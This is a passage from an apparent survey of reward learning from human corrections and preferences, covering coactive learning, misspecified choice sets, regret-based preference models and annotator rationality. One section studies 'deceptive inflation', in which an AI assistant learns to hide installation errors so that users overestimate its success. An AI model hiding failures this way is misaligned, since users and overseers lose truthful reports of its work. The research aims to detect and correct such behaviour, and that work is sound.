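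### Best push, better path or partial demonstration

The likelihood above treats a correction as the best of all possible pushes, apart from noise. Jeon and colleagues contrast this with treating the correction as an improvement, where the choice set contains only the corrected path and the original. A third approach treats the corrected stretch as part of a demonstration. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes one such method, by Zhang and Dragan, which extends local corrections to infer the whole path the person intended.

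The next table applies the three readings to the 6 cm push, starting with four equally likely weights. Only the first reading includes a penalty for effort.

| Weight on lowness | Best of all pushes | Better than before | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

If the system treats the push as an improvement, it learns that keeping the mug low matters but almost nothing about how much. The other two readings give definite but different answers. A system that treats the push as a demonstration infers that 6 cm is about as low as the person wants the mug to go. If the person stopped there to save effort, that inference underestimates the weight on keeping the mug low.

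A push is less informative than a full demonstration, even if we treat it as the best of all possible pushes. Jeon and colleagues point out that every corrected path ends where the original did, so a correction gives no evidence about whether reaching the goal is good.

Coactive learning treats a correction as an improvement on the robot's proposal. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) applied it to robot arms in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*. The robot proposes a trajectory, the person returns a slightly better one, and the robot adds the difference between the two trajectories' features to its weights. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) describes a fuller version, in which people can improve a trajectory by moving one point of it or by picking a better one from a ranked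 list.

This update is almost the same as the one Bajcsy and colleagues derived. They started from a choice among all possible pushes, but their approximations removed the other pushes and left a comparison with the original path. The main difference is that they spread the push along the path, whereas coactive learning changes only the corrected point.

Coactive learning does not need a noise model. It assumes that, on average, each correction closes at least a fraction κ of the gap between the robot's trajectory and the best one, minus some shortfall when the person does worse. Jain and colleagues prove that after T corrections, average regret is at most of the order of

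1 / (κ × √T) + (average shortfall) / κ

Weak corrections are enough, but learning from them is slow. Reducing κ from 1 to 0.1 makes the first term ten times as large, and compensating for that takes a hundred times as many corrections. If people consistently fall short, the second term never disappears. The guarantee concerns the quality of the robot's trajectories and does not ensure that the learned weights are correct.

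Jain and colleagues compared their method with one that treats every correction as the best possible trajectory. They tested both on household and supermarket tasks, using expert scores for 3,400 trajectories as the standard. The rival method ranked trajectories much less accurately in both settings, even though the researchers had tuned one of its parameters with hindsight. They attribute this to the contradictory examples it accumulated, since a correction treated as the best trajectory in one round could be worse than a later one. This is good evidence against treating corrections as optimal, but not against treating them as noisy choices with a penalty for effort, which the study did not test.

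### Pushes that change more than the person intended

In the two-feature example, an accidental sideways movement reduced the weight on the laptop. To prevent such errors, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the robot change only one weight after each push, that of the feature that changed most. Here it would pick lowness, which changed by 18, over the laptop feature, which changed by 6, and leave the laptop weight at 1. The choice depends on the units, since the robot would pick the laptop feature if it measured that feature in millimetres. Losey and colleagues avoid this by scaling all the features to the same sensitivity.

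In one simulation, the simulated person's pushes were noisy and biased towards their own body. The person had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps on average when the robot updated all the weights, and at 3.56 when it updated one at a time. The two rules performed identically when the simulated person pushed perfectly.

Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm. When the cup's angle and its height above the table both needed correcting, updating one weight at a time gave a more accurate final reward. When only the height needed correcting, the same rule protected the weight on the angle but learned the weight on height less accurately, probably because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot updated the wrong weight and discarded the intended change. The rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, but it had no significant overall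 effect on the regret of the path the robot followed or on the force and time people needed.

Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from the table's edge, so the reason for the correction is ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, try to remove this ambiguity. In their system, the robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the objects around it in a virtual scene, until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the motion stays the same, only the rearranged objects can explain the improvement. In the choice formula, the options are arrangements of the scene, each paired with the same motion.

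The researchers tested this on a scene where a laptop the robot had to avoid stood next to a cup it could ignore. When trained on corrections to the robot's path, all four models learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than the laptop itself. When trained on edits that moved the laptop, a model that described each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right area to avoid. Two models based on graphs of the scene learned to avoid too wide an area, and an earlier method that did not represent the scene in enough detail failed.

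The researchers made all the edits themselves, so the result does not show what ordinary users would do. An edit can also be ambiguous. Moving a laptop away from the robot may also move the laptop away from a cup, and the person may care about either distance.

### Preferences that no feature measures

A robot can also lack a feature for what the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a person pushes a cup closer to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance from the table. If its β is fixed, the robot has to explain the push with the features it has, and might conclude that the person wants a different speed or a different distance from a laptop.

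Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer β together with the weights. If some set of weights explains the person's input well, the robot's belief moves towards those weights and a high β. If none does, it moves towards a low β. At a low β, all weights predict nearly the same behaviour, so the belief about the weights hardly changes. This only works if the weights have a fixed overall size, which separates their scale from β.

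The method is illustrated with demonstrations given to a robot whose features measured efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. The robot inferred the right weights and the highest β from a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping a cup low. It also inferred the right weights from a real person's less tidy demonstration, but with a lower β. The third demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which none of the features measured. The robot's belief then spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

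The researchers suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask what the person means, or ignore the correction. Ignoring it keeps the robot from learning something false, but the person may be pushing for a good reason that the robot cannot represent. The robot also cannot tell from a low β whether it lacks a feature or the person is clumsy. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite error, in which a robot with many features finds a reasonable but wrong explanation for a push. Such a robot may need many more corrections before no explanation fits them all.

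Sometimes the robot models the right feature, but the person pays little attention to it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot ask for comparisons that focus on neglected features and tell the person what to look at. In simulations with few questions, their method beat standard question selection by up to 30.8 percent. The method started from demonstrations, but a robot could follow up corrections in the same way.

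### Corrections that depend on each other

The online update adds pushes together as if each were a separate judgement, but the robot updates its weights at every time step during contact, so one long push can count many times. If the sensors recorded ten steps that each implied the 18 cm change, the weight on lowness would rise by 9 instead of 0.9, unless the new path made the person let go sooner.

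Some corrections only undo earlier ones. In Losey and colleagues' study of the two update rules, participants reported making fewer of these corrections when the robot updated one weight at a time. With the additive update, an accidental push and its reversal cancel out. A system that kept a full belief over rewards and assumed that corrections were independent would count them as two pieces of evidence and could become too certain of its estimate.

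A single manoeuvre may also take several pushes. Someone steering a mug around a tall vase might lift the mug, then move it sideways. On its own, the lift looks like a preference for holding the mug higher. Losey and colleagues note that Li and colleagues extended their approach in 2021 to connected corrections like these.

### When the robot assumes the wrong alternatives

Even a careful push can mislead a robot that is wrong about what the person could have done. Suppose the person in the mug example has a weight of 2 and would like to push 12 cm, but can reach only 6 cm. A robot that knows this limit should favour a weight of 2 over a weight of 1 by 5.6 to 1, but one that assumes the person could have pushed any distance favours 1 over 2 by 8,100 to 1, as before.

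Freedman and colleagues studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person chose from, using simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds with lava and a goal. The simulated person picked the best option from one set, while the robot assumed a different set. Regret is the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set, so negative regret means the mistake helped. The best option overall is the best one in either set.

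| Robot's assumed set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks some of the person's options | yes | 0.04 |
| Has extra options | yes | −0.04 |
| Lacks some and has extra ones | yes | −0.001 |
| Has extra options | no | 0.23 |
| Lacks some and has extra ones | no | 2.06 |

The first two values are mirror images because swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the regret, as long as the person would choose the same option from both.

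The last case is the most harmful. In an example from the paper, the person can give only two demonstrations, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The options the robot considers leave out the other demonstration but include several shorter and safer ones, so the person seems to have picked the worst option. The robot infers that the person likes lava and long trajectories, when in fact the person dislikes both.

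Such reversals were rare but severe. The median regret was zero in every row, and the mean of 2.06 depends heavily on a few cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. With only 24 cases per row, the standard error of that mean is about 1.3, so the experiment is better evidence that severe reversals can happen than of how often they do. The sets were also mostly random. In one more realistic test, the simulated person considered only demonstrations that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed they had considered others too, which led to a regret of 0.67.

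Freedman and colleagues suggest using a larger choice set when in doubt, because a robot whose set includes all the person's real options cannot make the worst mistake. But the fourth row and the example of limited reach show that a large set can still do harm. For pushes, modeling where the person is standing and how far they can reach would help.

### When people step in

The likelihoods so far use only the correction itself. But a person who stops a robot after eight seconds has also let it continue for eight seconds, which is also evidence about the reward. Wang and Fitzgerald tried to learn from both the correction and the period before it, using 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

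One method turned each correction into pairwise preferences of two kinds. The first kind came from how the person corrected the robot, and assumed that the corrected path was better than the rest of the path the robot had planned. The method compared the two paths either as wholes or at 30 matching points. The second kind came from when the person intervened. One version assumed that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until then, and another that it first improved and then got worse. A neural network learned a value for each moment from these pairs, using a probit response model.

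The researchers could not observe people's true values, so they used two indirect tests. In the first, they inferred the task's goal from a correction and measured the divergence between the inferred distribution over possible goals and a target distribution centred on the true goal. In the second, they predicted how many seconds remained before the person would step in. The table shows results from the runs they used to choose their settings, and lower numbers are better in both columns.

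| Source of the preferences | Goal divergence | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| How: whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| How: matching points | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| When: steadily worse | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| When: better, then worse | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

Comparing matching points was best for finding the goal, and assuming a steady decline was best for predicting the intervention. A combined model with one value function of each kind did well on both tests. Most results changed little when the test data came from people whose corrections were not in the training data.

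Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that how and when people intervene provide complementary information. The averages support this, but in the final comparison the combined model was not significantly better than the steady-decline model on either test. The evidence that timing is useful is therefore stronger than the evidence that combining the two sources improves on timing alone.

The forecasts may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the learned values partly tracked elapsed time. The network's inputs included a measure of progress through the task, and the steady-decline model learned values that fall at every step. Putting the values in random order made most forecasts worse, but this would also happen if the values only tracked time. Every trajectory in the data ended in a correction, so the test measured how well the model predicted when a person would step in, not whether they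 would.

In the goal test, the researchers used the true goals as training targets, so the system did not learn them from people's preferences alone. They also did not use the learned values to control a robot, so it is unknown whether evidence from timing would reduce the number of corrections people must make.

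## The view that people judge decisions or prospects, not summed reward

Most systems that learn from people's comparisons of two robot clips are built on the assumption that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions in each clip were.

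Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe but drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because nothing bad has happened yet, but they suspect that most people would still prefer the second.

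### Partial return, regret and change in expected return

The value of a state, V(s), is the highest expected return available from that state onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the action's advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. These quantities give three ways to score a segment:

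- **Partial return:** the sum of the rewards along the segment.
- **Change in expected return:** the partial return, plus the value of the last state, minus the value of the first.
- **Regret:** the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over every step, so a lower regret is better.

Each score can go into the logistic rule in place of summed reward. (Earlier sections used "regret" for the reward a system loses by acting on a wrong reward function. Here it measures the decisions in a segment that a person is judging.)

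Suppose the scrape has a reward of −2, the crash has a reward of −10, and everything else has a reward of 0. Suppose also that the crash can no longer be avoided at the end of the first clip.

| | Drives at the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first state | 0 | −2 |
| Partial return | 0 | −2 |
| Value of the last state | −10 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | −10 | 0 |
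| Regret | 10 | 0 |

With β = 1, the partial-return model predicts that 88 percent of people will prefer the clip of the car driving at the wall, while the regret model predicts that almost nobody will.

Without chance events, the change in expected return is always the negative of regret. With chance events, that relation can fail. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 once in a thousand draws. Buying it is a bad decision, with a regret of 0.9 whether it wins or loses. But in a clip where the ticket wins, the change in expected return is 99. Someone who judges outcomes will prefer that clip to one in which nobody buys a ticket, while someone who judges decisions will have the opposite preference. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the question is presented in the interface.

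### What unlimited answers would reveal

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine which policies are optimal. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every decision in the segment was optimal. The comparisons rank all segments by regret, so the top-ranked segments contain only actions that are optimal in their states. The proof holds whether or not the answers are noisy.

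The comparisons do not determine the reward function, because replacing every reward with the advantage of the action taken would leave each segment's regret unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless in the original environment but could matter if the environment changed.

Preferences based on partial return can fail to identify even the best action. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that is equally likely to win or lose. A loss is worth −10, and a win is worth 11 in one case and 9 in another. The gamble is the best action in the first case, and the safe action is best in the second. A person who judges by partial return and makes no errors will prefer the win to the safe action and the safe action to the loss in both cases. A person who judges by regret would prefer the gamble in the first case, even when it loses, and the safe action in the second.

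Errors help here because their frequency reveals the size of a reward gap. At β = 0.1, people would choose the win over the safe action 75 percent of the time if the win is worth 11, and 71 percent if it is worth 9. At β = 1, they would choose the safe action only about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11 and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9, so the difference would be hard to detect.

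Short segments cause a similar problem without any gamble. Suppose an agent can quit for a reward of −3 or finish its task in two steps, which give a reward of either −1 each or −2 each. In single-step comparisons, a step towards finishing beats quitting in both cases. But the agent should finish only in the first case, where the two steps total −2, and quit in the second, where they total −4.

Noise does not determine the constant that can be added to every step's reward. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to every step makes it best never to reach the goal, rather than to reach it quickly. This would change people's answers under the regret model, though not under the partial-return model, because regret depends on which decisions are best.

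All these results assume that people follow the model in question, so they are reasons to want people to judge by regret but not evidence that people do.

### The delivery experiment

To see which model fits real answers, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants judged how a delivery van drove on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 from the van's reward, depending on the road surface. Coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. Reaching the destination added 50 and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either one ended the trip.

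Participants learned these amounts as sums of money and practised driving. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers excluded people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The next table shows each model's average loss on answers it was not fitted to. The last column converts this loss into the typical probability the model gave to the answer people chose.

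| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model improved on guessing by nearly twice as much as the partial return model did, although neither predicted individual answers well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable because people could answer "same", which counts as half a preference for each segment. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

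The regret model also needed fewer answers to learn a good reward. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, though regret usually did slightly better. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the segment pairs specifically to help the partial return model. Without those pairs, the partial return model did worse than choosing actions at random.

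This is good evidence that prospects influence people's judgements, but how much regret outperforms partial return probably depends on the task. In this task, most moves incur about the same penalty until the trip ends, so partial return is often similar for good and bad driving. The environment also had no chance events, so the experiment could not distinguish regret from change in expected return.

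The result has influenced how other researchers simulate human answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses comparisons of whole trajectories on the grounds that labelling short segments by summed reward would not match human judgements. If two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events, regret and partial return predict the same preference.

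### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most existing systems assume partial return, and many of them work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023). If people judge by regret, their answers depend on the sum of the advantages along each segment. A system that assumes partial return will therefore learn an estimate of the advantage and use it as a reward.

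An exact advantage function works well as a reward. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent gets the highest total by always taking the best action. The agent also learns quickly, because it finds out immediately whether an action was good. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on the learned advantage than when trained on the true reward.

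Errors in the estimate can be serious, however, because the comparisons leave a constant undetermined. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A step away from the goal has an advantage of −2 and a step back has an advantage of 0, so the loop totals −2. If the estimate is 1.5 too high at every step, the total becomes +1, and the agent can collect reward forever by moving back and forth. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will instead end its task, even when it should keep going.

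Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 simulated runs, comparing agents that treated the estimate as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better.

Adding segments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Taking the action with the highest estimated advantage avoids it, because adding the same constant to every action's advantage does not change which is highest. But an advantage function only describes decisions in the environment it came from. If a road closes, a van with only an advantage function may keep heading for it, whereas one with a reward function can plan a new route.

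*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) describes a method that learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) directly from regret-based answers. It uses a version of reinforcement learning that rewards some randomness. In this version, an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy assigns to that action. The method can therefore replace advantages with log-probabilities in the logistic rule and adjust the policy until it predicts people's answers.

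For example, suppose a policy gives the two actions in segment A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and the two in segment B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.72 and 0.20. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.20), or about 0.78. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which leaves no constant undetermined.

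The method needs neither a reward model nor a separate stage of reinforcement learning. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the method, citing the computational difficulty of that stage and criticism of the partial-return model.

### Changing how people answer

Developers could also keep their model and encourage people to answer in the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this in the delivery task:

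- **Showing the score:** the interface displayed each segment's partial return or regret. This is impossible in practice, because it requires the true reward, but it tests whether people would use the information.
- **Training:** people learned to calculate one of the scores and practised choosing by it.
- **Rewording the question:** the usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage regret, they asked which reflected better decision-making.

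They also trained people on the delivery task and then tested them on a different one, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Another version used a delivery grid with tunnels that moved the van to a random place. Regret and change in expected return differ on that grid, so they reworded the question separately for each. The table compares each group with a control group.

| Intervention | Intended model | People (group / control) | Answers closer to the model? | Better learned reward? |
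|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Showing the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | no |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Training, new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | no | yes |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | yes, p < 0.05 | yes |
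| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | not significantly | yes |
| Rewording, tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | not significantly | yes |
| Rewording, tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | not significantly | mixed |

Within a single task, both showing people the score and training them worked. After training, one group gave answers closer to partial return, but the reward function learned from those answers was still worse. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return.

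Training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new task tired people out. Participants trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the model than those trained in partial return. They also had less room to improve, because the control group's answers already matched regret fairly closely, and more closely than the partial-return group's answers matched partial return.

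The rewording results are weaker. In the tunnel version, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to encourage people to judge by change in expected return, but the only significant shift was towards regret. The groups were also small, and the statistical tests treated each answer as independent. Answers from the same person are probably related, so the p-values for the groups of nine or ten people may overstate the evidence.

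### Single answers from language models

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between these models largely disappear when people compare single answers from a language model. The regret of an answer is the reward of the best possible answer to the prompt minus the answer's own reward. The best possible reward is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when their regrets are subtracted, leaving the difference in reward that the ordinary logistic rule uses.

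Developers often train a chatbot for conversations with several turns by maximising the score of each reply separately. If the score is a reward, this neglects the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that the same procedure makes sense if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for what can follow. For example, a clarifying question may give the user nothing immediately but lead to a better answer later.

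The models also differ when people judge unfinished reasoning. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an incomplete line of reasoning by imagining where it is likely to lead and comparing that with the best result it could have reached. If so, summed reward may be adequate for finished answers but not for their intermediate steps.

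### What people expect to happen next

The regret model assumes that people know the best way to continue. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which they do not. A robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. Trajectory A takes one step to the left edge, and trajectory B takes two steps towards the treasure. A person who wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, close to the treasure, will prefer A. A system that knows how the grid works, and assumes that the person does too, will wrongly conclude that there is a large reward at the left edge.

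They propose scoring a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the person's estimate of the last state's value. Suppose the treasure is worth 10 and each step costs 1. The person might value the left edge at 9 and the end of B at 8, which gives A a score of 8 and B a score of 6. The system learns the rewards and the person's value estimates as separate functions, so it can attribute the preference for A to a mistaken estimate without adding a reward at the left edge.

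Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation recovers the person's goals under two main assumptions. A reward function must be able to express the person's preferences about complete futures, and the person must prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first to the one they imagine following the second. The result holds even if the beliefs behind those imagined futures are wrong.

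The model also recovers the right goals if people judge by partial return, whereas a partial-return model generally fails if people judge by bootstrapped return. The evidence comes from proofs and simulated choices, which do not show that real people satisfy the assumptions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same kind of score, with the true optimal values for the future. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a score between partial return and regret. This score accounts for the future but requires less knowledge of how the environment works than regret does.

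People may also doubt that the agent will act well. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, compare a short road along a cliff, which is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one, with a longer road inland. Their model therefore replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the person expects the agent to follow.

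They tested whether such expectations matter by showing people a video of a self-driving car before asking them to compare clips of its driving. One group saw the car drive safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also included only answers given with extremely high confidence. The experiment is modest evidence that expectations about the agent affect preferences.

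In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent acted at random and how often the simulated person expected it to. When the agent acted at random 30 or 50 percent of the time, accurate expectations produced the best results. When it did so 10 percent of the time, answers from a person who expected perfect behaviour produced a better agent than answers from one with accurate expectations (average returns of 3.11 versus 1.47).

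### What people believe has already happened

People can also be mistaken about what the agent has already done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people who see only part of an agent's behaviour. It uses the logistic rule but replaces each trajectory's return with the average return over what the person believes might have happened. These beliefs serve as the grounding function in the choice formula.

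One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose installation fails half the time, and a success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −2, a hidden failure −4, and not trying 0. Installing is then worth 2 on average if errors are visible and 1 if they are hidden.

After a hidden failure, the user sees no message and cannot tell whether the assistant failed or never tried. If the user thinks there is a 25 percent chance of a hidden failure, the empty log seems worth −1. Hiding errors then seems worth 2.5 on average, more than installing openly, so a system that treats the user's answers as accurate will learn to hide errors. If the user thinks the chance is 75 percent, hiding errors seems worth only 1.5, and the system will install openly.

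Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent gains by making people overestimate its results. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to keep people from underestimating its results. For example, it might prove that an installation succeeded by producing long logs that the user does not want.

Suppose observations do not depend on chance, and the agent's policy looks best to people but is not truly optimal. On average, people must then overestimate this policy more than they overestimate a truly optimal policy that does not look best, or underestimate it less, or both. This is because a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The agent's policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the agent's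 policy.

A system that has an accurate model of people's beliefs can correct for some of these errors. In four small simulated cases, ordinary reward learning never found the optimal policy, while a version given the person's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attribute one of the three to luck, because the answers did not fully determine the reward. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the user's answers cannot show how much they dislike the trick in that case.

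*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people judge a behaviour by a few features, each of which they believe to be present to some degree, rather than by forming probabilities over everything the agent might have done. This could help with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If the system accounts for the judges' belief that the hand was holding the object, it can treat their approval as evidence that grasping is good.

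The system can learn from people who are wrong about some examples. Suppose an evaluator rates pieces of code by four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. Only one piece contains a security flaw, and the evaluator misses it. The ratings then give no information about security flaws, and even a reward function that favours them fits the ratings perfectly. Adding one piece of code with a flaw that the evaluator notices can fix this, even if the evaluator still misses the first flaw, as long as the system knows which features the evaluator believed were present.

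In general, a set of examples is sufficient if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed were in the examples. This result assumes that the evaluator can score each example exactly.

Since nobody has a complete list of the features people use, Lang and Forré propose taking features from the internal representations of a large AI model. The method would still work if the evaluator's features and beliefs were weighted sums of the model's, and if the feedback left no ambiguity about the reward. A larger set of features is more likely to include what the evaluator cares about, but requires more varied examples. The proposal is theoretical, and it is an open question whether the features of existing models match human beliefs closely enough.

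## The view that reliability varies by person, question and feedback type

Most systems use a single β, often 1, for all their data. This assumes that a reward gap of a given size always produces the same error rate, whether people are comparing two clips or steering a robot with a joystick, and whether they are experts or beginners. If the assumption is false, the system gives careless answers too much weight and careful ones too little.

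Suppose route A is better than route B by 1 under reward 1 and worse by 1 under reward 2. Each answer in favour of A multiplies the odds for reward 1 by exp(β), and each answer in favour of B divides them by exp(β). A person picks A in one careful comparison (β = 2). They also steer the robot three times with an awkward joystick (β = 0.25), and each time it ends up on route B. The correct odds are exp(2 − 0.75), or 3.5 to 1 in favour of reward 1. A system that uses β = 1 throughout gets exp(1 − 3), or 7.4 to 1 in favour of reward 2.

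### Reliability by feedback type

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it helps to estimate β separately for each type of feedback. Because β and the size of the reward appear only as a product, they added a calibration phase in which they told a real or simulated person what the reward was, asked for feedback based on it, and found the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to learn rewards the system did not know.

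In their simulations, a robot crossed a grid of coloured squares, and the reward depended on the colours. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons or stops. When the feedback was very noisy, using the fitted β led to much lower regret than using β = 1 (regret is again the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward). The fitted β also did about as well as the true β. When people were more reliable than β = 1 implies, using β = 1 did little harm.

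Overestimating β is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it, because a single human error can almost rule out the true reward when β is too high, while a β that is too low mainly slows learning.

Ghosal and colleagues also give a proof that underestimating β is safe when the person makes no errors, because the true reward is then a best fit at any β. The proof has a gap, because it shows that the person's choice is the best option under the true reward, but maximum likelihood compares different rewards for the same choice. If option A is truly better than option B by 0.5, a reward that makes A better by 1 gives the choice of A a higher probability at β = 1 (0.73 against 0.62). Both rewards rank A above B, so the error may not affect behaviour. This matches the simulations, where underestimating β made the learned reward values less accurate but barely changed regret.

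The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with demonstrations from people who neglected the future or attended only to intense moments. When a simulated person had both biases, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. Fitting β did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because the best β for them varied with the reward function and the fitted value did not carry over to new rewards.

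β also affects which type of feedback is most informative. At high values, demonstrations gave the most information, in line with the earlier simulations of error-free people. At low values, comparisons gave more. A demonstration is a choice from a very large set, and an unreliable person will often land on an option that reveals little about the reward. In a comparison, the system can offer two options that differ in a useful way.

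In a later study, seven people had unlimited time to answer comparisons but gave demonstrations under time pressure, with a robot that kept sliding unless they pressed a key. Fitting β significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the system could choose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001).

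These p-values overstate the evidence if the tests treated all 35 trials as independent, since each person contributed five. The researchers also made the demonstrations hard on purpose, so the study shows that a large difference in reliability matters, but not how large such differences usually are. Calibration is another obstacle, because people find an invented standard for good writing harder to follow than a table of rewards for coloured squares.

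### Reliability by person

Some methods give each annotator a separate β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites examples by Yamagata and colleagues and by Barnett and colleagues, as well as work by Daniels-Koch and Freedman on annotators' expertise.

If two people share a reward function, we can compare their β values from their choices. Suppose one picks A over B 88 percent of the time and the other 62 percent. The log-odds are about 2 and 0.5, so the first person's β is about four times as large. But if their rewards can differ, the second person may be just as careful and care less about the difference between A and B. One β per person may also be too crude, since someone can judge recipes more reliably than tax advice.

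A system with a separate β for each person can work out whom to ask, though the most reliable person is not always the best choice. In the route example from the first section, where the two rewards disagree about which route is better, a comparison gives 0.30 bits of information if the person has β = 1 but only 0.025 bits if they have β = 0.25.

Now suppose the system already knows that A is better and needs to find out whether the gap is 2 or 4. A person with β = 1 provides 0.032 bits, more than twenty times the 0.0012 bits from a person with β = 3. The more reliable person would pick A almost every time in either case, while the less reliable person makes enough mistakes for their frequency to indicate the size of the gap.

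### Reliability by question

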